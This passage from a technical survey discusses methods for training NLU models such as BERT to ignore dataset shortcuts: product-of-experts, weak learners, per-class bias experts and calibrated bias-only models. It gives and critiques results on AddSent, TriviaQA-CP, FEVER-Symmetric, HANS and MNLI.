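Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, repeated the test with BERT as the main model. They replaced the sentence scorer with a much smaller pretrained network as the bias-only model. The BERT baseline scored 53.98 on AddSent, above Clark and colleagues' best result. Part of this lead may come from the test, since Sanh and colleagues used a fixed set of distractors that had been the most damaging to BiDAF, not to BERT.

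The product of experts raised BERT's AddSent score only to 54.92, and its F1 on ordinary SQuAD fell from 88.68 to 83.11. When Sanh and colleagues added the main model's ordinary cross-entropy to the loss with a weight of 0.3, BERT scored 56.80 on AddSent and 86.49 on SQuAD. They suggest that the small network had learned useful information along with the shortcuts, so removing all of it did harm. (Their table also lists Clark and colleagues' product of experts at 57.64 on AddSent, but the original figure is 47.17.)

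If developers can generate distractors, they can train on them directly. Jia and Liang found that a model retrained this way learned to ignore the last sentence. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) addressed this weakness by putting the distractors at random positions and varying the fake answers. Clark and colleagues accept that extra training examples can easily solve tests like AddSent. They aimed to improve robustness from general knowledge of the shortcut, though the number and pronoun filter goes somewhat beyond that.

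### Withheld question types in TriviaQA

Clark and colleagues made a second question-answering test, TriviaQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". They sorted the questions in TriviaQA into those about people, those about locations and the rest. The location version removes location questions from training and tests only on them, with 60,133 training questions and 1,992 test questions. The person version does the same with questions about people, with 52,953 training questions and 2,865 test questions.

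A model trained without location questions can learn that place names are rarely the answer. The bias-only model captures this by predicting the answer only from the tags of a standard tagger that marks names of people, places and organisations. Untagged tokens get the average score of the tagged ones, so that the bias-only model doesn't also learn a general preference for names.

The classifier that sorted the questions was about 95% accurate, so some location questions probably remained in the location version's training set. They may be useful, because the planted-shortcut experiments showed that the method needs some training examples where the shortcut is wrong.

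The scores are exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model gives exactly the right answer:

| Training method | Withheld locations | Withheld people | In-distribution, location version | In-distribution, person version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.23 | 39.69 | 59.27 | 55.26 |
| Reweighting | 40.14 | 39.96 | 59.18 | 55.38 |
| Product of experts | 44.42 | 40.58 | 60.02 | 55.20 |
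| Learned-mixin | 41.15 | 41.31 | 61.64 | 56.08 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 47.77 | 44.37 | 57.74 | 54.83 |

The full method gained 6.5 points on the location version and 4.7 on the person version, and lost only 1.5 and 0.4 points in-distribution. Without the penalty, the gate again nearly closed, averaging 0.25 on the location version's development data, compared with 5.01 with the penalty.

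Clark and colleagues suggest that the gains on people were smaller because the main model has trouble distinguishing people from organisations and groups. If so, the baseline never learned a strong preference against people, so there was less of a shortcut to remove. The product of experts gained 0.9 points on people, about one standard error for a test set of that size.

### Claim-only models on FEVER

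In FEVER, the shortcut is the wording of the claim, so the bias-only model sees the claim without the evidence. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained such a model together with BERT and tested BERT on FEVER-Symmetric. They compared the product of experts with debiased focal loss, RUBi and an earlier method by Schuster and colleagues:

| Training method | FEVER development | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|
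| Baseline | 85.99 | 56.49 |
| RUBi | 86.23 | 57.60 |
| Schuster and colleagues' reweighting | 84.6 | 61.6 |
| Debiased focal loss | 83.07 | 64.02 |
| Product of experts | 86.46 | 66.25 |

The product of experts gained 9.8 points on FEVER-Symmetric without losing accuracy on the ordinary development set. Debiased focal loss gained 7.5 points but lost 2.9 on the development set.

Schuster and colleagues reweight the training examples instead of using a bias-only model. Before training, they find a weight for each example so that no phrase in the claims strongly predicts one label. With these weights, the share of "did not" claims labelled Refuted falls from 83% to 35%. The scores in the table come from their own experiments, where reweighting gained 3.3 points over the baseline.

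### How much the FEVER scores can show

Schuster and colleagues scored models only on the new pairs in FEVER-Symmetric, three for each of the 239 original pairs. That gives 717 pairs and a standard error of about 1.8 points for a single score. If two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 2.6 points. The product of experts scored 2.2 points higher than debiased focal loss, which is therefore weak evidence that the product of experts is better.

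Leaving out the original pairs also unbalances the test. In each group of three, the new claim appears once with each label, but the original claim appears only with the opposite of its original label. A model that uses wording alone to give every original claim its original label would get one pair in three right. A model that gives each one the opposite label would get two in three, or 67%, without using the evidence. The product of experts probably didn't score 66.25% this way, since reversing the labels would have lowered its accuracy on the development set.

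Results also vary between training runs, as Schuster, Shah and colleagues warn on the dataset's GitHub page. Over five runs, their baseline averaged 57.46% (± 1.6) and their reweighting 61.62% (± 1.2), this time with no loss on the development set. They also released a second version of the test with new cases, split into 708 pairs for development and 712 for testing, so researchers can tune a method without using the test pairs.

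Later experiments with repeated runs found smaller gains for the product of experts:

| Experiment | Baseline, FEVER-Symmetric | Product of experts, FEVER-Symmetric | Change on FEVER development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 56.49 | 66.25 | +0.5 |
| Utama and colleagues, first version | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Utama and colleagues, second version | 64.4 ± 0.6 | 65.5 ± 0.7 | −2.5 |
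| Sanh and colleagues | 55.13 ± 1.5 | 59.95 ± 3.3 | −3.6 |

The 2025 rerun by Korakakis and colleagues found a gain of 6.0 points on the first version of the test and a loss of 1.9 on ordinary data. A gain of 4 to 6 points with a loss of 2 to 4 is therefore a better estimate than the original result. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained the main and bias-only models together, while Utama and colleagues and Sanh and colleagues froze the bias-only model first, which could explain some of the difference. The quality of the claim-only model's probabilities may matter too, as Xiong and colleagues argue.

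Some of the gain on FEVER may come from label frequencies rather than wording. In the public training data, 55% of the claims are Supported and only 20% are Refuted, while the development set has equal numbers of each label. A claim-only model learns these training frequencies along with the telltale phrases. As explained earlier, the product then moves the main model towards the prediction it would make if all labels were equally common, which suits the balanced development set.

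### Why the penalty helped only on question answering

Utama and colleagues found no advantage for the learned-mixin on FEVER-Symmetric. With a default penalty weight, it scored 60.4% on the first version of the dataset and 64.9% on the second, slightly below product-of-experts on both.

The strength of the bias-only models could explain the difference between the tasks. The SQuAD scorer can't distinguish between words in a sentence, and the TriviaQA model uses only named-entity tags. A main model can probably exploit either shortcut more fully than these bias-only models do, so multiplying in their predictions at normal strength removes only part of the bias. The penalty compensates by enlarging the gate.

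*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports that RoBERTa, choosing only between Supported and Refuted on FEVER, scored 79.1% from the claim alone and 92.2% with evidence. The plain product of experts may already remove most of a shortcut this strong.

The question-answering comparison also favors the penalty, because Clark and colleagues tuned its weight on the test sets, while Utama and colleagues did no tuning. A main model that overcorrects for the bias also has an advantage on both question-answering tests, because AddSent adds a misleading sentence that resembles the question, and in TriviaQA-CP the right answer is nearly always of the type withheld from training. The learned-mixin lowered average F1 on the other question-answering datasets in Mikula and colleagues' experiments.

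## Bias-only models built without naming the bias

In the experiments so far, developers knew the shortcut before training and built the bias-only model around it. Finding a shortcut in a new dataset is slow and may require details of the annotation process that only the dataset's creators have. In 2020, three groups instead assumed that shortcuts are simpler than the task itself, so a limited model will learn them first. They called such models weak, shallow or lower-capacity learners. Here, a weak learner sees the whole input, but its developers restrict its size, training data or training time.

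### Evidence that shortcuts come first

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used a planted shortcut to test the assumption that models rely on shortcuts early in training. They added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. In the strongest version, the digit matched the correct label in 90% of those pairs and a wrong label in the rest. During training, they tested BERT on two sets, one where the digit was always right and one where it was always wrong. Early on, BERT scored 100% on the first set and almost 0% on the second, so it was relying on the digit and ignoring the sentences.

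A single digit is about the easiest shortcut for a model to learn, and natural ones may take longer. Clark and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 follow-up that some shortcuts may be complex, but they expect these to do less harm because models are less likely to learn them.

### A full-size model trained briefly

A weak learner made by stopping BERT's training early would barely change the main model's training. Utama and colleagues found that an early checkpoint usually gives its chosen label a probability of about 0.4, only slightly above the one third of a random guess. If b is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the main model is uniform, the product's gradient on the correct label's score is −0.6 for a bias-aligned example and −0.7 for a bias-conflicting one. Ordinary cross-entropy gives −0.67 for both.

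They therefore train on a small sample several times over:

1. Draw a random sample of the training set, with 2,000 examples for MNLI or 500 for QQP, the question-pair dataset.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the main model on it, for three passes on MNLI or four on QQP.
3. Freeze this copy, run it on the rest of the training set to get b, and train the main model against it.

Utama and colleagues chose the sample size and number of passes without any out-of-distribution data. They looked for a weak learner that was right on 60% to 70% of unseen training examples and gave more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9. Because the weak learner is trained on a sample separate from the examples it scores, it can't have memorised their labels.

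However, the weak learner is very overconfident. Suppose its answer is right 65% of the time, it gives that answer a probability of 0.95, and there is no other evidence. The optimum P(y | x) / b then gives the same answer a probability of only about 0.05, so the main model should learn to reverse the weak learner's answer instead of ignoring it.

Utama and colleagues trained ten of these weak learners and tested them on MNLI's development set, which they split by whether a simple classifier got each example right. They did this with two classifiers, one based on word overlap and one on the hypothesis alone. The weak learners got 79% to 85% right where the overlap classifier succeeded and 56% to 59% where it failed. For the hypothesis-only split, the ranges were 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. The weak learners evidently used both shortcuts. But a model that relied on only one shortcut would get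 most of the examples wrong where that shortcut's classifier failed, so the weak learners had also learned something else, either more shortcuts or some real inference.

A weak learner that covers several shortcuts leaves the main model with even less training signal from bias-aligned examples. Utama and colleagues use annealing to offset this, raising b to a power that falls steadily from 1 to 0.8 during training. The power works like the learned-mixin's gate but follows a fixed schedule. When they let the power fall to zero in a test with reweighting, the main model returned to the baseline's performance on PAWS, the set of question pairs with high word overlap. A model can evidently still pick up a shortcut late in training.

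With the product of experts and no annealing, HANS accuracy rose from 61.5% to 68.5%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 80.7%. On PAWS, F1 for non-duplicate pairs rose from 17.6 to 69.4, compared with 61.2 with named overlap features. On ordinary QQP data, F1 for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4, compared with 84.3 with the named features.

FEVER-Symmetric accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.3%. Utama and colleagues list this result beside the 66.2% that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got with a claim-only model. The two scores are close, but the second came from a different experiment whose baseline scored only 56.5%, so comparing them is a poor way to judge how much naming the shortcut helps.

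### A very small BERT

Sanh and colleagues limit the model's size instead. Their weak learner, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million in the main model. They train it on the same full dataset, and it reaches 67% on MNLI. On HANS, it gets 99.8% of the entailed pairs right and 0.4% of the others, so it answers "entailment" almost every time the words overlap.

Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong. It predicted contradiction for 46% of them, nearly all with a negation in the hypothesis. It predicted entailment for another 51%, most with at least five words in common between the two sentences. In one pair, TinyBERT predicted entailment even though the premise describes a commercial center with few attractions for visitors and the hypothesis describes it as having many. The sample also suggested that words such as "dull"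 and "boring" often led to a prediction of contradiction, a shortcut that Sanh and colleagues had not looked for.

These counts cover only TinyBERT's confident errors, so they don't show how it gets other examples right. Some of these apparent errors may be due to wrong labels. Sanh and colleagues found that confident errors fall in a region of the training data that earlier researchers called "hard to learn", where many examples are mislabelled. The product of experts gives confident errors the largest gradients, so it can amplify bad labels along with useful counterexamples.

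Training against TinyBERT raised the main model's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 26.7% to 56.4% and lowered it on entailed pairs from 98.1% to 81.1%. MNLI accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Adding ordinary cross-entropy to the loss, as on SQuAD, reduced the drop on MNLI to 1.2 points but lowered accuracy on the non-entailed pairs to 41.4%.

The method did little to counter the hypothesis-only shortcut. On MNLI's matched hard test set, the baseline scored 77.0%, while the main model scored 76.5% with the product alone and 77.6% with the added cross-entropy. On the mismatched hard set, both versions scored slightly below the baseline.

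The results on question answering and FEVER were also modest. TinyBERT's F1 was only 41.1 on SQuAD and 16.0 on AddSent, and the main model's gains on AddSent were small, as described earlier. On FEVER-Symmetric, adding cross-entropy reduced the gain from 4.8 to 2.7 points but almost eliminated the drop on FEVER's development set.

### The size of the weak learner

Sanh and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with weak learners of 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak learner grew, the main model improved on non-entailed HANS pairs up to a point, while its MNLI accuracy fell slightly at first and then sharply. With the largest weak learner, the main model got 97% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones. It scored 28% on MNLI, which is worse than random guessing.

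The two HANS figures average 50%, the same as always answering "non-entailment", although Sanh and colleagues describe the result as better out-of-distribution generalization at the expense of in-distribution performance. More likely, the larger weak learner fitted most training labels confidently, so its few errors became the main source of gradients. The right answer on those examples always differs from the weak learner's, so the main model would have learned to disagree with it.

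The best size for the bias-only model may also depend on the shortcut. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained bias-only models of several sizes on examples that show a known shortcut. They tested one group on MNLI pairs in which every hypothesis word appears in the premise but the label is not entailment. The baseline got 28.6% of these right. Training against logistic regression raised this to 38.9%, against a tiny BERT to 45.3%, and against a full-size BERT to 37.8%.

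For the claim-only shortcut in FEVER, the full-size BERT worked best. Zhao and colleagues conclude that no single size suits every shortcut. Their FEVER results call for some caution. Several of their debiased models also scored about 93% on ordinary FEVER data, where the baseline scored 86%, and removing a shortcut that still works on that data should not raise scores that much.

### Two models of different capacity trained together

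Clark and colleagues first tried the 2019 procedure with a frozen low-capacity model, and the main model always did poorly, sometimes close to random guessing. Their low-capacity models were probably strong enough to learn much more than the shortcut. They therefore developed mixed capacity ensembling, which trains both models at once. The combined prediction multiplies the two models' outputs and the class prior, and the loss has two terms:

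L = CE(p̂, y) + 0.2 · CE(p_low, y)

CE is cross-entropy, and p_low is the low-capacity model's own prediction. If the low-capacity model learns a simple pattern, both terms fall, but if the high-capacity model learns it, only the first does. The low-capacity model therefore tends to learn the simple patterns, leaving the rest to the high-capacity model, which developers use at test time.

This incentive is weak, so Clark and colleagues also push the models to learn conditionally independent features. For each model, they fit a small linear classifier to predict the label as well as possible from that model's features alone. If both models' features contain the same cue, the product counts it twice, so training can lower the loss by removing the cue from one model.

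On MNLI, the smaller model was a bag-of-words network. The accuracy of the larger model, BERT, rose from 75.6% to 77.6% on the hard subset and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS, but fell by 1.0 point on ordinary data. In the same experiment, a frozen hypothesis-only model raised accuracy on the hard subset further, to 79.8%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.4 points. The independence constraint made almost no difference on MNLI but mattered much more on VQA-CP, where the method reached 66.1% with it and 37.3% without it. The baseline reached 57.7%.

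### Comparison with named shortcuts

The table shows HANS accuracy and the change in MNLI accuracy for the product of experts with each kind of bias-only model:

| Bias-only model | HANS, baseline | HANS, debiased | Change on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named overlap features (Clark and colleagues, 2019) | 62.4 | 67.9 | −1.3 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 61.5 | 68.5 | −3.8 |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples, with annealing | 61.5 | 66.8 | −2.6 |
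| TinyBERT | 62.4 | 68.8 | −3.2 |
| TinyBERT, with added cross-entropy | 62.4 | 67.9 | −1.2 |
| Bag-of-words network, trained jointly | 61.0 | 64.4 | −1.0 |

Using a weak learner as the bias-only model can improve HANS accuracy as much as using named features, but it usually reduces MNLI accuracy more. HANS is a favorable test for weak learners because word overlap is a simple cue and TinyBERT relies on it almost completely.

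*Guide the Learner* reports a more direct comparison on FEVER, using the product with added cross-entropy and either TinyBERT or a claim-only BERT as the bias-only model. The main model scored 62.6% on FEVER-Symmetric with TinyBERT and 65.2% with the claim-only model, which also gave slightly better accuracy on ordinary data. Each setup had six runs, with standard deviations above 2 points, so this is moderate evidence that naming the shortcut still helps.

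Weak learners may have an advantage when the test data contain other shortcuts. Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with confidence regularization and tested them on four other inference datasets, without tuning for each one. When the bias-only model used overlap features, accuracy rose on two datasets and fell slightly on the other two, whereas with the weak learner it rose on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

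### What else a weak learner knows

A weak learner can also classify an easy example correctly without relying on a bias. Recognizing that "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" mostly requires the knowledge that dogs are animals and fields are outdoors. A small model that takes both sentences as input might make that comparison, which a hypothesis-only model can't. Training against the small model would then suppress legitimate knowledge, as He and colleagues warned about their bag-of-words model.

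Several of the results above support this objection. The briefly trained BERT models got about half of the hard examples right, and Clark and colleagues' frozen low-capacity models left their main models with close to chance accuracy. When Sanh and colleagues trained on SNLI, the product with TinyBERT lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 78.1% on SNLI's hard subset, where a debiased model should do better, and from 55.3% to 49.3% on a diagnostic set of inference problems. However, it raised accuracy on the science questions in SciTail from 69.7% to 74.1%.

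Added cross-entropy and annealing both restore some of the lost training signal, but they do so on every example, including those where the weak learner did use a shortcut. Clark and colleagues have a partial remedy for visual question answering. Knowing that a "How many" question calls for a number is legitimate, even though it doesn't require the image. At test time, they let the low-capacity model rule out answers it gives a very low probability, and the main model chooses among the rest. This raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 66.1% to 68.4%.

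### One bias-only model per class

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, trace part of the problem to the softmax, in which lowering one class's probability raises the others. Suppose a weak learner has learned only that overlap suggests entailment and negation suggests contradiction. Given a neutral pair with neither cue, it may assign low probability to both labels and therefore high probability to "neutral". Product-of-experts training then treats the pair as biased, although it contains no shortcut.

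Jeon and colleagues replace the single weak learner with one binary classifier for each class, which they call a bias expert:

1. Train TinyBERT on all the classes, and record the probability q that it gives to each example's correct label.
2. For each class, train another TinyBERT to separate that class from the rest. Multiply the loss by q^α for examples of the class and by (1 − q)^α for all others.
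3. Freeze the experts, apply a softmax to their outputs to get b, and train the main model with the product of experts plus cross-entropy at a weight of 0.3.

The weights focus each expert on its own class's shortcuts. With α = 0.2, the value used for MNLI, an example of the expert's class gets a weight of 0.98 if q is 0.9 and 0.55 if q is 0.05. The final softmax brings back competition between the classes, but only after the experts have finished training.

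The main model scored 72.6% on HANS and 82.7% on MNLI. It scored 68.1% on FEVER-Symmetric, compared with 63.1% for the baseline, and lost no accuracy on ordinary FEVER data. When Jeon and colleagues kept the example weights but used three ordinary multi-class weak learners, HANS accuracy was 68.5%. When they used binary experts without the weights, it was 70.0%, so most of the improvement came from separating the classes.

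The experts also improved the trade-off between MNLI and HANS accuracy. With experts trained for less time, the main model matched Sanh and colleagues' 83.3% on MNLI and scored 71.0% on HANS, compared with 67.9% for theirs. The best result may be inflated because it used the α that worked best on HANS, 0.2, but the 70.0% without weights did not depend on α. MNLI accuracy still fell by 1.8 points in the main experiment, so the experts continue to suppress some useful learning.

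### Switching between two losses

*Guide the Learner* keeps the ordinary bias-only model and asks of each example whether the main model is using the same words. It computes an attribution score for every token by multiplying the token's input vector by the gradient of the predicted class's score, element by element, and taking the length of the result. The cosine similarity between the two models' lists of scores, ρ, is near 1 if they rely on the same tokens and near 0 if they rely on different ones. The loss is

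L = ρ* · L_PoE + α(1 − ρ*) · L_CE, with ρ* = ρ^(p̂_y^β)

L_PoE is the loss on the combined prediction, L_CE is cross-entropy on the main model alone, and α and β are settings. If ρ is 0.3, β is 1 and the combined prediction gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, then ρ* is about 0.32 and L_CE has most of the weight. If that probability is only 0.05, ρ* is about 0.94 and L_PoE has almost all of the weight.

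On the pair about the woman selling bamboo sticks, for example, a main model that relied on "money" instead of "not" could keep learning.

When trained on MNLI with TinyBERT as the bias-only model, the method matched the plain product's 68.1% on HANS and was 1.7 points more accurate on ordinary MNLI data. It scored 1.5 points higher on HANS and 0.5 points lower on MNLI than the product plus cross-entropy at a fixed weight. Most of the benefit over the plain product could therefore come simply from adding cross-entropy.

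The FEVER experiment used the claim-only model, which targets a named bias, so it tests the switching but not whether the method works on an unnamed shortcut. Attribution raised FEVER-Symmetric accuracy from 65.2% to 67.0% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points. The 1.8-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

### Scoring examples for data selection

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses the same sum of log-probabilities to choose training data for image classifiers. The method first trains a biased model and, after each pass, weights every example by exp(−loss / median loss). An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05, so the model concentrates on whatever it learned first. The method then freezes this biased model and trains a second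 model against it.

Each example gets two difficulty scores, its average loss while the first model trains and its average loss while the second trains. The first score should reflect the background or other shortcut, and the second should reflect the object. Fazla and Hashemi select examples with a high first score, where the shortcut seems to fail, and use the second score to choose among the rest. They then train an ordinary classifier on the selected 10% of the data.

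On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On handwritten digits whose color predicts the label, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 83.4%, and average accuracy also rose.

A random 10% sample with equal group sizes, which requires group labels, did slightly better on Waterbirds, at 92.7%. Much of the gain there probably comes from balancing the groups, which depends mainly on the first model. Choosing examples by the second score may matter more on the colored digits, where the balanced sample averaged only 71.7%, though its results varied widely between runs.

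## Calibration of the bias-only model

Product-of-experts training uses the bias-only model's probabilities, not just its top choice. A bias-only model that always picks the label favored by the shortcut can therefore still distort the main model's training by giving that label too much or too little probability. A calibrated model's probabilities match observed frequencies, so if it gives class 1 a probability of 0.8 on each of a thousand examples, about 800 of them belong to class 1. Xiong and colleagues argued that the bias-only models in use by 2021 were poorly calibrated, and that correcting their calibration would make main models more robust.

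### A shortcut that is right 80% of the time

Suppose there are two classes, the shortcut points to the correct one 80% of the time, and nothing else in the input is informative. The true probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2, and the main model's optimum, P(y | x) / b, depends on what the bias-only model outputs:

| Bias-only probability of the favored class | P(y \| x) / b for the two classes | Main model's probability of the favored class |
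|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.33 and 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 and 4.00 | 0.17 |

All three bias-only models make the same predictions, so each is 80% accurate. Only the calibrated one leaves the main model neutral toward the shortcut. With an underconfident b of 0.60, the main model still follows the shortcut, and with an overconfident b of 0.95, the main model goes against it.

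When the rest of the input is informative, b's overconfidence changes the main model's choice only if the other evidence is weak. If b gives a class a probability of 0.95 (odds of 19 to 1) when the true odds are 4 to 1, it overstates the odds from the shortcut by a factor of 4.75. The main model then picks the wrong class only if the other features also favor the class b favors, but with a probability below 0.83 (odds of 4.75 to 1).

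### When miscalibration lowers robustness

The first of two theorems by Xiong and colleagues makes this argument general. It assumes two equally common classes, a main model that has reached its optimum, and a shortcut x_b that is conditionally independent of the other features x_r given the label. Let S(l) be the set of examples on which the bias-only model gives class 1 the probability l. The calibration error on this set is

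e(l) = |l − P(y = 1 | S(l))|

The debiasing performance D(l) is the share of these examples on which the main model chooses the same label as P(y | x_r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut. The theorem states that

if e(l) ≥ δ, then D(l) declines as e(l) increases.

Strictly, the proof shows that D(l) cannot rise beyond the threshold δ, so it may also stay level.

The threshold depends on how much the shortcut's true reliability varies within S(l) and on α, the lowest probability that the other features ever give to their preferred label. The theorem limits this variation by assuming that P(y = 1 | x_b) stays within ε of some value l₀. If α is below 1/2 + ε / (2l₀(1 − l₀) + 2ε²), then δ is less than 2ε. For example, δ is below 0.10 when l₀ = 0.8, ε = 0.05, and α is below about 0.65.

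Calibration errors in the bias-only model matter less when the labels are clearer. If the other features always gave one label a probability of at least 0.9, the bias-only probability in the 80% example could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.97 without changing any of the main model's predictions. Xiong and colleagues therefore expect calibration to matter most in language tasks, where annotators often disagree about the right label.

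Calibration alone doesn't make a bias-only model useful. A model that outputs 0.5 for every example is perfectly calibrated when the two classes are equally common, but training against it is the same as ordinary cross-entropy training. The theorem covers this case through ε, which is large because such a model puts strong and weak shortcuts in the same set. Calibration also wouldn't prevent the over-compensation on Clark and colleagues' Dependent set, where b was right on average for each token but the independence assumption failed.

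The theorem also does not relate D(l) to a score on HANS. D(l) measures agreement with an ideal prediction on inputs distributed like the training data, and the theorem does not give the size of the decline. Xiong and colleagues state that both theorems extend to more than two classes in a more complex form, but they prove only the two-class versions.

### When the main model gives up a correct prediction

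The second theorem concerns in-distribution accuracy. Let ŷ be the most probable label given the whole example, which is the best possible prediction on data like the training data. The main model at its optimum departs from ŷ exactly when

b_ŷ > P(ŷ | x)

With two classes, the main model predicts ŷ if P(ŷ | x) / b_ŷ is larger than (1 − P(ŷ | x)) / (1 − b_ŷ), which simplifies to P(ŷ | x) > b_ŷ. This step does not need the independence assumption. If the true probability of ŷ is 0.9, the main model predicts ŷ when b_ŷ is 0.8 but predicts the other class when b_ŷ is 0.95.

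Some of these departures are intended, since even an accurate b makes the main model give up predictions that depend on the shortcut. The theorem does not distinguish them from the departures that overconfidence causes. It also implies that a less confident b always keeps the main model closer to the best in-distribution prediction, and that with a uniform b the main model never departs from it. A rise in in-distribution accuracy is therefore not evidence that b has become better calibrated.

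In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues had already observed this in practice. Most of the accuracy lost by a main model trained on MNLI with the product of experts came from examples that the shortcut explains. Multiplying the bias-only predictions back in at test time restored the baseline's accuracy, as expected, because this reverses the division by b.

### Measuring and correcting the error

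Xiong and colleagues measured the calibration of four bias-only models on their training sets, using the classwise expected calibration error. For each class, they sorted the examples into bins by predicted probability, took the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency of the class, and averaged the gaps. They then applied two standard calibration corrections.

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores z by one number T before the softmax:

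b̃ = softmax(z / T)

T is chosen to minimize cross-entropy. A T above 1 makes the predictions less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. In the 80% example, a T of 2.12 turns 0.95 into 0.80. Dividing the scores by T is the same as raising b to the power 1/T and rescaling, so temperature scaling amounts to a learned-mixin gate with the same value for every example. Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability.

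A single T can't correct a model whose errors differ between classes. Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for whichever class it prefers, and is right 90% of the time when that is class 1 but only 60% when it is class 2. Dirichlet calibration can correct both cases, because it learns a matrix W and an intercept c:

b̃ = softmax(W log b + c)

Dirichlet calibration is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. If W has 1/T on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and c is zero, the formula reduces to temperature scaling. The full version has more parameters, so a penalty on c and on the off-diagonal entries of W helps prevent overfitting. The full version can also change the model's top choice.

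The calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| Bias-only model | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, claim-only | 7.11 | 6.23 | 1.73 |
| MNLI, word overlap | 9.83 | 7.70 | 4.47 |
| MNLI, hypothesis-only | 3.01 | 2.38 | 0.87 |
| MNLI, BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 7.41 | 3.07 | 1.45 |

On MNLI, the overlap model and the briefly trained BERT were overconfident, while the hypothesis-only model was underconfident.

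Dirichlet calibration also raised the overlap model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, whereas the other three models gained at most 2.1 points. The likely cause is how the labels were weighted. Two thirds of MNLI's labels are non-entailment, so a two-way model that scores 54.8% is overpredicting entailment, as it would under Clark and colleagues' equal weighting of the two labels. Any gain from Dirichlet calibration with this model could therefore come from more accurate predictions as well as better-calibrated probabilities.

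### MoCaD and its results

Xiong and colleagues call their procedure MoCaD, for modeling, calibrating and debiasing. It trains the bias-only model, calibrates it, and then trains the main model against the calibrated predictions. They tested it with the product of experts, DRiFt, the learned-mixin and inverse reweighting, which divides each example's loss by b_y. They used BERT as the main model and ran each setting five times.

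The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy before and after Dirichlet calibration, with standard deviations. The last column gives accuracy on MNLI pairs that contradict common cues in the hypothesis, with the hypothesis-only model as the bias-only model. The baseline scored 56.5% on FEVER-Symmetric, 61.2% on HANS and 72.6% on these MNLI pairs.

| Combination method | FEVER-Symmetric, first version | HANS, overlap model | HANS, briefly trained BERT | MNLI, cue-contradicting pairs |
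|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 62.0 ± 1.3 → 65.9 ± 1.1 | 68.1 ± 3.4 → 70.7 ± 1.5 | 69.0 ± 2.4 → 70.7 ± 1.0 | 76.8 ± 2.4 → 77.6 ± 2.1 |
| DRiFt | 62.3 ± 1.5 → 65.7 ± 1.4 | 66.5 ± 4.0 → 69.8 ± 1.9 | 69.1 ± 1.3 → 69.4 ± 1.1 | 76.3 ± 1.6 → 79.0 ± 1.6 |
| Inverse reweighting | 60.8 ± 1.2 → 63.8 ± 2.2 | 68.4 ± 1.2 → 69.4 ± 1.3 | 64.7 ± 2.6 → 68.2 ± 0.8 | 77.1 ± 2.0 → 80.8 ± 2.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 59.8 ± 2.7 → 61.5 ± 2.4 | 65.5 ± 3.7 → 62.7 ± 2.6 | 66.5 ± 1.1 → 66.4 ± 1.2 | 78.2 ± 2.0 → 83.2 ± 2.2 |

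In-distribution accuracy changed as follows, from baselines of 87.1% on FEVER and 84.2% on MNLI:

| Combination method | FEVER | MNLI, overlap model | MNLI, briefly trained BERT | MNLI, hypothesis-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | 84.0 → 87.1 | 82.8 → 84.1 | 80.7 → 82.3 | 83.2 → 82.7 |
| DRiFt | 84.2 → 87.4 | 81.8 → 83.6 | 80.2 → 81.9 | 83.5 → 82.8 |
| Inverse reweighting | 84.3 → 87.0 | 82.5 → 83.7 | 78.7 → 81.5 | 83.1 → 82.5 |
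| Learned-mixin | 84.7 → 87.5 | 84.1 → 84.3 | 83.1 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 80.1 |

The gain was clearest on FEVER. The product of experts improved by 3.9 points on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric, about five times the standard error across runs, and by 3.2 points on the second. But temperature scaling, which doesn't change the bias-only model's predicted labels, added only 1.3 and 0.5 points on the two versions and lowered accuracy on FEVER's development set from 84.0% to 82.0%.

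FEVER's labels are unbalanced in training but balanced in the development set, which may explain part of this difference. Dirichlet calibration can adjust each class separately, so it can fit the training label frequencies better than temperature scaling. The main model is then less likely to learn these frequencies, which helps on the balanced tests whether or not it relies less on telltale phrases.

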